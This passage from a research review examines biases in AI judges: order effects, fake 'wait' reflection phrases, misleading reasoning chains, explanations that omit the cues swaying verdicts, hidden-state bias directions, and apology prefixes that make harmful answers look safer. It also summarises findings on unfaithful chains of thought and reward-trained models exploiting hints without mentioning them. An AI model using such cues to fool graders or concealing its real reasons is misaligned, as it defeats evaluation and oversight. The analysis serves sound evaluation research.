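| R1-70B | 61% | 72% | 73% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 93% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 85% | 71% | 82% |

R1 and V3 clearly favoured the later answer. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on examples that begin with long reasoning and end with a final answer. A model trained this way may treat the first answer as a step in the reasoning and the second as its conclusion.

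Wang, Lou and colleagues tested whether text that looks like reasoning sways judges by inserting a short phrase between two answers, in which the writer seems to stop and think again. The phrase increased the DeepSeek models' preference for the later answer, although neither answer had changed. The researchers call this "superficial reflection bias" and describe it as a weakness of reasoning models.

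Their figures on answer order don't support that description very well. V3 doesn't reason before answering, yet it had by far the strongest preference for the later answer. Across the four datasets, its accuracy was 20 to 54 points higher when the right answer came second, compared with 3 to 25 points for R1. V3 also followed the same pattern as the reasoning models when the phrase was present. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute this to training data the DeepSeek models share, which is plausible, but it would mean the effect depends on the data rather than on whether the judge reasons.

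A simpler explanation may be that "wait" between two statements also usually means, in ordinary writing, that the writer has found something wrong with the first. Any language model could have learned this. If so, judges from other developers should respond to the phrase as well.

### The same phrase in other judges

Zhou and colleagues included the phrase in JudgeBiasBench. They used 500 pairs and always put the better answer first, so the phrase favoured the worse one. This test avoids the filtering problem that affects their results on length and formatting, because they didn't rewrite the answers or filter the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives flip rates for eight of their judges, both with the phrase and when the better answer moved from first place to second without the phrase.

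| Judge | Flip rate, phrase inserted | Flip rate, order swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.7% | 30.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | 19.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 8.7% | 25.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 45.8% |

The most susceptible judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model. It lost about 149 of its 441 correct verdicts, while R1 lost about 45 of 394. Non-reasoning models can therefore have this weakness too. But Qwen2.5-7B isn't typical of them, since Kimi K2 doesn't reason and was about as steady as o4-mini.

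Qwen3-8B has the lowest flip rate in the table, but this is weak evidence that the phrase had little effect on it. When the order of the answers changed, so did 45.8% of its correct verdicts, which means that it chose whichever answer came first on about 40% of all pairs. The phrase pushes a judge towards the second answer, so it had to overcome Qwen3-8B's strong bias towards the first. The same problem affects GPT-3.5-Turbo and, to a lesser extent, Kimi K2. R1 and o4-mini show little sign of favouring the first answer, so their low flip rates are better evidence that the phrase had little effect. Some of their flips would probably have happened on a rerun without the phrase too, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure that for this cue.

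*Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias* tests six kinds of imitation reasoning, including fake chains of thought. It reports that reasoning models were more susceptible than ordinary ones, especially on matters of preference, but more robust on factual questions.

The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. On JudgeBiasBench, the ordinary models differ so much that the result depends heavily on which one a researcher chooses for comparison. R1 looks robust compared with Qwen2.5-7B but slightly weak compared with Kimi K2.

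### Showing the judge the reasoning behind an answer

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested judges on the long reasoning that models actually produce, which is a closer imitation of thought than a stock phrase. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical, and had a model write its reasoning and a short answer to each. Ten judges then assessed the answers, once without the reasoning and once with it. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of their own.

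The table shows results for Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, answered by Qwen3-8B. Tu and colleagues report errors as a share of all answers. This report converts those figures into the share of wrong answers and the share of right answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning |
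|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 80% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong, based on their size and their own accuracy on such questions, and the others as weak. Every weak judge accepted more wrong answers when shown the reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". Its reasoning placed the song on the wrong album, then proceeded coherently to the wrong name. Tu and colleagues think such reasoning misleads weak judges because everything after the early mistake is consistent.

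A judge's approval of its own reasoning doesn't explain the effect. Qwen3-8B approved 61.4% of its answers when it judged each one immediately after writing it, and 61.7% when it acted as a separate judge and was given the answers with their reasoning.

Within a model family, size helped only a little. The larger Llama model accepted fewer wrong answers than the smaller one both with and without the reasoning, but the reasoning raised both models' acceptance rates by about 16 points. Among the Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter version's rate changed least, mainly because it already accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers without the reasoning.

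The two GLM models offer a rare test of whether training a judge to reason makes it more receptive to reasoning. Zhipu AI made GLM-4-Z1-32B by training GLM-4-32B to reason. The reasoning version was the stricter judge, but adding reasoning to wrong answers raised its acceptance of them by 38 points, compared with 22 for GLM-4-32B. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the increases were 37 and 24 points. This fits the idea that reasoning models give too much credit to reasoning, but it is only one pair, and a judge that starts by accepting 19% of wrong answers has more room to rise than one that starts at 61%.

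### Are strong judges more selective?

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with access to the reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 63.4% to 76.2%. GPT-4o's stayed at 74.0%.

But these judges mostly became stricter. Claude rejected more of the wrong answers, but also nearly half of the right ones. Only 23% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, and when most answers are wrong, a judge can gain accuracy just by rejecting more answers. By the standard signal-detection measure, all three judges became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, though the difference could be due to chance. On HotpotQA, the extra strictness didn't help, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4% for Claude and from 78.6% to 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

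This may still be a sensible response to bad reasoning. Qwen3-8B's chains on these questions are often full of guesses, which give a judge grounds for doubt. But if strong judges were assessing the reasoning, they should also reject wrong answers that come with more polished chains.

Strong judges accepted most wrong answers when they saw DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning for them. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude went from 12% to 63%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, judging its own answers, from 18% to 94%. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6% for GPT-4o and from 90.0% to 55.8% for Claude. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong. How well strong judges tell right answers from wrong ones therefore seems to depend on which model wrote the reasoning.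 A judge that rejects a small model's wrong answers may still accept many from a model as capable as itself.

The size of these jumps is less certain, because the judges accepted surprisingly few of DeepSeek-V3.1's bare answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o accepted only 64% of them, compared with 93% of Qwen3-8B's, although both models were right about 95% of the time. The bare answers may have differed in form, but that can't explain the results with the reasoning included, where GPT-4o accepted 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers and 29% of Qwen3-8B's.

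### Working that a judge could check

Maths should be the easiest case, since a judge can verify the steps. On GSM8K, weak judges seemed to benefit a great deal from seeing the reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but only because it accepted 99% of the answers. Since 94% of the answers were right, accepting all of them would have been almost as accurate.

Tu and colleagues therefore also made a balanced set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers from MATH500, a collection of harder problems. The table gives each judge's accuracy.

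| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 62.1% |

Five of the six judges became less accurate. With only 140 answers, the small drops could be chance, but Qwen3-14B's drop is far too large for that. It had judged bare answers fairly well, but adding the working led it to accept nearly nine in ten of the wrong ones.

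The judges might have caught more of the errors if they had been able to write out their own working, which is how reasoning helped judges in earlier experiments on maths and code. Tu and colleagues did not test this because it would have required too much computing, so their results only show how much someone else's reasoning sways judges that have to answer at once.

### Fluency and factual accuracy

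Real reasoning differs from one answer to the next in many ways, so Tu and colleagues also altered it deliberately. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. These interrupt the reasoning but are otherwise harmless. They then made one or more of the statements false. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted when the statements came at the beginning. In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were right.

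| Judge | Answer only | Original reasoning | Four true, irrelevant statements added | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For the two Qwen3 models, the interruption removed the entire benefit that an answer had gained from its reasoning. This is good evidence that the smooth flow of the text had influenced their judgments, because the original reasoning was all still there.

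The strong judges were no less sensitive to the interruption. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 30 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost nothing, although nearly half of the answers were right. The same statements appeared with both right and wrong answers, so they gave no information about which answers were right. Style can evidently also sway a strong judge toward rejecting answers, when the judge treats messy reasoning as proof of a wrong answer. Tu and colleagues warn against this inference, because developers mostly train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, and a right answer can follow flawed reasoning.

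The false statements had a smaller effect than the interruption. Making one of the four statements false lowered acceptance by 2 to 5 points for the Qwen3 models and GPT-4o. Adding more falsehoods lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to around 50%, while GPT-4o's varied between 8% and 23% with no clear trend. Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy matter. However, the false statements were irrelevant to the question, so the test doesn't measure how well judges detect a false claim that the answer depends on.

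The placement of the true statements also mattered. When they came at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 86.0% of the answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%, much closer to their rates for the original text. DeepSeek-V3.1 still accepted only 1.8%.

Some judges will pass a response that opens as if to reason and then stops. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this can happen even when the judge has the correct answer for comparison. In its tests of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the rate of these false passes did not fall steadily with size.

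## Does the written reasoning show what decided the verdict?

An AI judge can give good reasons for a verdict without mentioning the cue that caused it, and existing tests suggest that this happens often. Most judges will explain a verdict on request, and the explanations usually sound sensible, but a developer who suspects that a judge favours long answers may not be able to confirm it by reading them.

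### Three routes to the same explanation

Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to a user who asks why ice floats. Answer A correctly explains that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. Answer B gives trapped air as the reason. The judge picks A. Someone then pads B to three paragraphs without adding any facts, and the judge switches to B, explaining that B "gives a fuller account". The judge could have produced that explanation in three ways.

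B's extra length may have led the judge to favour it before the judge wrote anything, and the judge may then have generated reasons to support that choice. If so, it would still have picked B with a different explanation or none.

Alternatively, the reasoning may have decided the verdict but given the criteria the wrong weights. Suppose the judge compared the answers on accuracy and completeness and preferred B, but B's length had made completeness seem like the main criterion, so the mistake about trapped air counted for little. The explanation would then describe the comparison correctly but omit why completeness mattered so much.

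Or the judge may have counted length as a merit and used "fuller" to mean "longer". The cue is then in the written reasoning, but a reader will probably take "fuller" to mean that B contains more information.

The verdict that came first and the shifted weights both produce rationalisations, but a judge that openly rewards length is not rationalising.

The remedies differ too. Fixing the criteria before the judge sees the answers should help if the judge has shifted how much each criterion counts, and it did help DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. It would do little for a judge that decides first and explains later. If a judge counts length as a merit, telling it not to may be enough.

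The written reasoning is rarely enough to tell these cases apart. In R1's trace about the fictional captain, a claimed majority changed the standard for a good answer, which looks like a shift in how the judge weighted its criteria. Qwen2.5-14B tends to repeat persuasive language in its justifications, which looks more like counting a cue as a merit. But in both cases, the model could have reached its verdict before it wrote the reasoning.

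### Checking whether the explanation mentions the cue

In the standard test, the experimenter records the judge's verdict on the original answers, adds a cue, and records the verdict again. If the verdict has moved towards the cue, the experimenter checks whether the judge's explanation mentions the cue. For example, if padding moves 20 verdicts and five of those 20 explanations mention length, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

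Researchers developed this test on question-answering models rather than judges. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts its history. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models answering exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

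The test has two weaknesses. Some verdicts would have changed on a rerun even without the cue, so an explanation that doesn't mention the cue omits nothing in those cases. A low acknowledgement rate also doesn't show whether the judge
 settled on a verdict before reasoning or the cue changed how much weight it gave other considerations, because the explanation wouldn't mention the cue in either case.

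### Invented authors and dates

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the test to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added two invented labels, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, or attributing one to a person and the other to a language model. Then they swapped the labels.

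GPT-4o picked the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950. With the labels swapped, GPT-4o picked that same answer 42% of the time, a shift of 30 percentage points. The table gives the shift for each pair of labels.

| Label favoured | GPT-4o, factual answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, factual answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
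| 2025 over 1950 | 30 points | 16 points | 16 points | 4 points |
| Human over AI | 4 points | 16 points | 6 points | 22 points |
| Human over unknown source | 7 points | 14 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| AI over unknown source | 4 points | 4 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Each test had only 100 pairs, so the smallest shifts could be chance, but the larger ones are not. An "expert" label affected GPT-4o more than a "human" label did. On the factual answers, the "expert" label produced a shift of 18 points compared with an unknown source.

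None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judges praised the clarity, fluency or completeness of whichever text they had picked.

The explanations leave out the note partly because of the prompt, which asked for the verdict first and then a brief explanation of why the chosen response was better. It also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. A judge following these instructions would describe the text, not the note underneath. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't rely on such explanations to reveal a bias, but it provides much less evidence about judges that reason before they decide.

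The date is arguably a fair thing to consider, because a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date. GPT-4o did give the date more weight for factual answers than for stories. But it never said that an answer might be out of date, though it could have given that reason if it was using the date sensibly.

### Judges that do mention the label

A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found that some judges mention the labels in their explanations and are still swayed by them. It tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. On the factual answers, four of the six never mentioned the date. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Those shifts were about as large as those of GPT-4o (30) and Llama 3 70B (37),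 whose explanations never mentioned the date.

In these mentions, the judge seems to count the cue as a merit. Marioriyad and colleagues give the example of an explanation in which the judge praises the newer response for having more current information. Mentioning the cue is more honest than leaving it out, but the verdict is no less biased.

Qwen3-235B mentioned labels more than any other judge, and its results show how loosely the mentions follow the effect on its verdicts.

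| Label | Shift, factual answers | Explanations mentioning it | Shift, stories | Explanations mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Human or AI author | 7 points | 2% | 25 points | 0% |
| Author's age | 17 points | 0% | 20 points | 0% |
| Author's ethnicity | −3 points | 46% | 5 points | 4% |

The date shifted the judge's verdicts on stories almost as much as on factual answers, but the judge almost never mentioned the date when explaining its story verdicts. Perhaps the judge mentions a label when it sounds like a legitimate reason, and a recent date is a more plausible reason to prefer a scientific explanation than a story. Ethnicity doesn't fit that account, since Qwen3-235B mentioned it in nearly half of its explanations of factual verdicts, although ethnicity had no clear effect on which answer won. The largest shift was 74 points towards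 stories by "educated" authors, but only 13% of the explanations mentioned that label.

The mention rates cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that didn't change. A rate of zero means that none of the explanations for changed verdicts contained a mention. A rate of 57% is harder to interpret, because the mentions could all come from explanations for changed verdicts or mostly from the others.

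### Does silence prove rationalisation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have inferred too much from explanations that omit a cue. Such an explanation may be incomplete without being false, because a model's computation is spread over billions of numbers and any explanation in words has to leave most of it out.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the written reasoning affects the answer, using three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that answered reasoning questions containing a hint. By the standard test, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. They replaced each unfaithful chain with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the models had settled on their answers before writing the reasoning, removing it should not have changed those answers. In many settings more than 20% of the answers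 changed, and in one setting 60% did. They also split the hint's effect into the part that passed through the chain of thought and the part that bypassed it. Even hints that the chain never mentioned affected the answer partly through the chain.

This is good evidence that shifted weights, or something like them, occur. A cue can change the reasoning, and through it the answer, without appearing in the text. In most settings, however, the majority of answers stayed the same when the reasoning was removed, as one would expect if the model had often reached its verdict before writing the reasoning.

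Another of their arguments is weaker. The chance that at least one chain mentioned the hint rose steeply as they sampled more chains per question. For Gemma 3 4B and a hint attributed to a professor, it was close to 90% with 16 samples. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would also reach about 90% if the samples were independent. A developer normally sees one explanation, which would usually not mention the hint. Extra samples barely helped for hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of marked answers.

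The objection affects how a developer diagnoses the problem more than what they should do about it. If padding has shifted the judge's weighting, the explanation reflects real reasoning, but readers still can't tell from it that padding was the cause.

Whether a reasoning model appears to mention a hint also depends on whether one reads its chain of thought or its shorter reply to the user. Young searched both for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A keyword search is crude, and these models were answering exam questions rather than judging, but the gap is large enough to suggest that anyone checking a reasoning judge should read its chain of thought as well as its reply.

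### Recording the evidence before the preference

*Faithful or Fabricated?* treats rationalisation as a problem of cause and effect. A judge produces a verdict and an explanation, and both should depend only on the texts. The condition for the verdict is

P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts),

and the same should hold for any measurable property of the explanation. An experimenter can therefore keep the texts fixed, change the cue, and attribute any systematic change to it.

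The experiment used five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 comparisons. In most tests, the two summaries of a document were paraphrases by the same language model. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers showed the judges each pair without labels, with labels saying that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software, with those labels swapped, and with an uninformative badge.

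To measure rationalisation separately from bias, the researchers checked whether the explanation changed in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between the explanations written with and without a cue, from zero (identical) to one (opposite). They also checked whether the wording had shifted towards the cue, for example by praising a padded summary for its detail or an assertive one for its precision.

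Comparing the explanations is a sensible way to catch a judge that rewrites its reasons to suit a label, but the results for labels are hard to interpret. The average distance between the two explanations was 0.75 to 0.81. Under the published formula, that would make them nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible when they defend the same verdict on the same texts. The direct verdicts are puzzling too. Gemma-2-9B chose one of the two summaries in 54% of pairs without labels and in 100% when that summary carried the language-model label. After the labels were swapped, it still chose the same summary in 80% of pairs. If it had simply favoured language models, its preference should have reversed.

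The padding results make more sense. The table compares three prompting methods, with the range across the five judges.

| Method | Shift towards the padded summary | Change in the explanation | Explanations that echo the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points | 0.14 to 0.18 | 30% to 55% |
| Criteria listed in the prompt | 9 to 14 points | 0.22 to 0.28 | 48% to 70% |
| Evidence recorded first | 0 to 2 points | 0.08 to 0.11 | 15% to 26% |

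In the method that worked best, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and supports every note with a quotation. It can't state a preference yet, and it can't change the notes later. It then scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes, and the total decides the verdict. This makes it harder for the judge to choose a winner first and justify the choice afterward, because it has to base each score on evidence it has already collected. Every criterion also counts equally, so the judge can't change the weights. A longer summary could still score higher on completeness, but a lower conciseness score should offset some of that.

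Listing the criteria without recording evidence was worse than asking for a direct verdict. The headings may have given the judge more places to reward padding. The prompt may also have contributed. The paper describes this method as reasoning before the verdict, but the printed prompt puts the verdict first and the explanation second.

Ties account for some of the success of the evidence-first method. Without labels, it produced ties in 82% to 94% of pairs, which leaves few verdicts for a cue to change. But the option to declare a tie doesn't fully explain the result. With criteria alone, Gemma-2-9B declared a tie in 84.0% of pairs without labels and in only 21.5% with them. With recorded evidence, it did so in 93.7% of pairs without labels and 92.5% with them.

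A tie was the right verdict for most of these pairs, so the method also needs testing on pairs where one summary is clearly better. The judges did choose language-model summaries over those from older software in at least 97% of comparisons, but the paper doesn't report which method they used.

### Looking inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked in the model's internal state for the effect of a cue, before the model had written any explanation. They had judges score answers from 1 to 10, with and without additions such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable additions lowered the scores of all seven judges, by an average of 0.85 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.61 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1. Favourable additions had little effect overall.

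In three open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers recorded the hidden state (the list of numbers a model passes from one layer to the next) at the last position before the score. The judge had written nothing by then, because the prompt allowed only a number.

They selected cases where an addition had lowered the score by at least two points and compared the hidden states with and without it. The differences tended to point the same way, which gave them a "bias direction", *v*, for each cue. They could then change the hidden state *h* in the middle of a calculation:

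h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the judge score a plain answer as if it contained the cue, and a negative α should undo the effect of a cue that is present. If the direction were only a by-product of biased scoring, neither should change the scores much.

Both worked. The table shows how far Llama 3.1 8B's scores moved when the researchers added a direction to its hidden state. For comparison, it also shows the effect of adding a different cue's direction and random directions of the same strength.

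| Cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 3.43 points | 1.38 points | 0.31 points |
| An author from a disliked group | 2.65 points | 1.04 points | 0.28 points |
| Doubtful citations | 1.62 points | 0.71 points | 0.21 points |

A push of the same size in a random direction did very little, so the result isn't just due to damaging the model. Another cue's direction had less than half the effect of the matching one, so the judge seems to represent different cues in partly different ways, and the direction doesn't just lower scores in general.

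Subtracting the direction was less successful, closing between 52% and 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores for the three cues that Xu and colleagues highlight. They conclude that the direction is sufficient to produce biased scores, but they don't claim that cues act only through it.

The experiments on hidden states support the suspicion that when a judge gives a score and then explains it, the explanation comes too late, because the cue has already changed the state that produced the score. None of these experiments included written reasoning, so they don't show whether the verdict also forms early in a judge that reasons first. Several hundred words of analysis might change the state again.

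When GPT-4.1 was told to mark strictly, unfavourable additions lowered its scores by 0.36 points without written reasoning and 0.35 with it. Under milder instructions, the drop was 0.75 without reasoning and 0.86 with it. Reasoning evidently didn't remove the effect. The judge may have reached its verdict before writing the reasoning, or it may have reasoned its way to a lower score because of the reviewers' complaints.

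One could separate these possibilities by adding the bias direction before the judge starts to reason, then replacing its reasoning with the reasoning it wrote about the plain answer. If the score stayed low, the verdict probably came before the reasoning, whereas a recovered score would mean the cue had been acting through the reasoning.

The judge's hidden state was also a better predictor of lost points than the text. The researchers tested this on three sets of questions they hadn't used to find the directions. Given one answer that would lose points and one that wouldn't, a simple formula based on the hidden state ranked them correctly 82% of the time. A language model that read only the text was correct 63% of the time. This check requires access to the judge's internals, which developers don't have for most commercial models.

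### Do explanations become more faithful as models grow?

"Faithful" reasoning can mean that the answer depends on the written steps, or that the steps mention what influenced the answer. The evidence on model size differs between these two meanings.

Larger models clearly depend more on their written steps when a task requires them. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 open models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes, writing down the positions after each swap. Xin then replaced one line of a model's working with a wrong arrangement and checked whether the final answer followed the mistake. It did so 16% to 18% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 billion parameters, and 97% to 100% of the time in those with 14 billion.

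Ability explains some of this trend, since a model that loses track of the letters also can't follow a mistake correctly. But the trend remained when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own working had been right up to that point. Further training after the initial stage made almost no difference in models with 4 billion parameters or more.

These models needed the written steps, because without them they did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. Judging often doesn't require written steps, since a judge can score an essay or a story immediately, as score-only judges do. Xin notes that Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models relied less on their chains of thought on many tasks. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to affect the verdict when a judge checks a proof than when it compares two stories.

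A judge that depends on its written steps can still be misled by a bad step. Xin's models returned to the correct answer after a planted mistake in at most 6% of cases. If padding leads a large judge to overrate completeness in the second sentence of its reasoning, the verdict may follow faithfully from that sentence.

The evidence on whether models mention cues in their written reasoning is more mixed. Young gave 12 open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, exam questions containing hints. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The number of parameters active at a time explained only 7% of the variation between models.

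Capability predicted how often models acknowledged hints better than size did. The six models that were most accurate without hints acknowledged hints 78% of the time on average when given them, compared with 60% for the other six. Newer models also acknowledged hints more often than older ones from the same developer. The rate rose from 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and from 56.3% for QwQ-32B to 68.3% for the slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

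These rates depend heavily on the grader, because an AI judge also has to decide whether a chain acknowledges a hint. Claude Sonnet 4 put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a combination of keyword searches and three other models put it at 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models by the first method and first by the second. Both methods show a gap between more and less accurate models (78% against 60% by the first, 96% against 66% by the second) and gains from newer models. But they give opposite results for size in the OLMo models, where the 32-billion-parameter model acknowledged hints more often than the 7-billion one according to Claude and less often according to the other method.

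Other findings are less hopeful. According to Xin's summary, Hase and Potts (2026) found that larger models were no more faithful without special training, and the benchmark *MonitorBench* (2026) found that more capable models tended to be harder to monitor. It also found that monitoring worked better when the decisive factor shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer.

Size is an equally poor predictor of how often a judge mentions the labels. Among the open judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested, the largest, Qwen3-235B, mentioned them most, but the Gemma model with 27 billion parameters mentioned them far more often than Llama 3 with 70 billion.

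Training a model to reason seems to make it somewhat more likely to mention what influenced its answer, depending on what the training rewards. Zaman and Srivastava cite a finding by Chua and Evans (2025) that reasoning models mention hints more often than ordinary ones. But Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning based on final answers brought only modest gains, which soon levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Developers who train judges by rewarding correct verdicts could have the same problem, because a judge can earn that reward without mentioning the cue it followed.

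## Do these findings hold for judgments of harm and ethics?

An AI judge often can't check whether an answer is harmful the way it can check a sum. The same facts about household chemicals can serve as a safety warning or as instructions for causing harm, and people disagree about how much detail is too much. Some style cues are also evidence of safety in ordinary data. Chatbots tend to apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so an answer that opens with "I'm sorry" is probably a refusal and probably safe. A judge could agree with human annotators most of the time just by looking for apologies, and its mistake would show only when a harmful answer included one.

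### An apology in front of the same answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had both people and AI judges compare the safety of chatbot answers. A range of chatbots answered 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material, and their answers formed 2,303 pairs. Three trained annotators compared the answers in each pair, and then eleven AI judges did the same. The judges came from five model families, each with at least one larger and one smaller version, and they could call a tie.

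The researchers added one cue at a time to the answers. One prompt was a request for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The apology version began with an apology and a claim to be unable to respond, followed by the same tweets. Other versions cited a fake source, ended with an offer of further help, or gave the same content at greater length.

In the tie test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that added the cue. Both are equally harmful, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original, so a judge that always chose the altered copy would score +100.

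The win-rate test is closer to normal use. The researchers added the cue to all of one chatbot's answers, had the judge compare them with a second chatbot's answers, and measured how many percentage points the first chatbot's win rate changed.

| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win rate | Length, tie test | Length, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
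| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

When both copies of an answer contained the same harmful text, GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic one safer. The effect was much weaker when the two answers differed in content, but a 15-point shift could still easily reverse a ranking of two chatbots. Random variation doesn't explain the shift, because when GPT-4 Turbo judged the same answers again, it changed 5.7% of its verdicts but the win rates moved by only half a point.

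Length had almost no effect on the win rates, and in the tie test most judges that reacted to length preferred the shorter copy. Perhaps judges of general quality reward length because longer answers are often more helpful, whereas longer answers are no more likely to be safe. If so, the cues most likely to mislead judges in any field are the ones that usually accompany good answers there. Citations don't fit this idea, because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, yet most judges marked answers down for fake citations.

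Model size had different effects in the two tests. Llama 3 70B preferred the apologetic copy more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter version did (66 versus 48), but its win rates changed half as much (6 points versus 12). A fixed bonus for apologies, like the bonus for polish described earlier, would produce this pattern. The 48 is probably too low, because the smaller model strongly favoured whichever of two identical answers came first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so those choices cancelled out.

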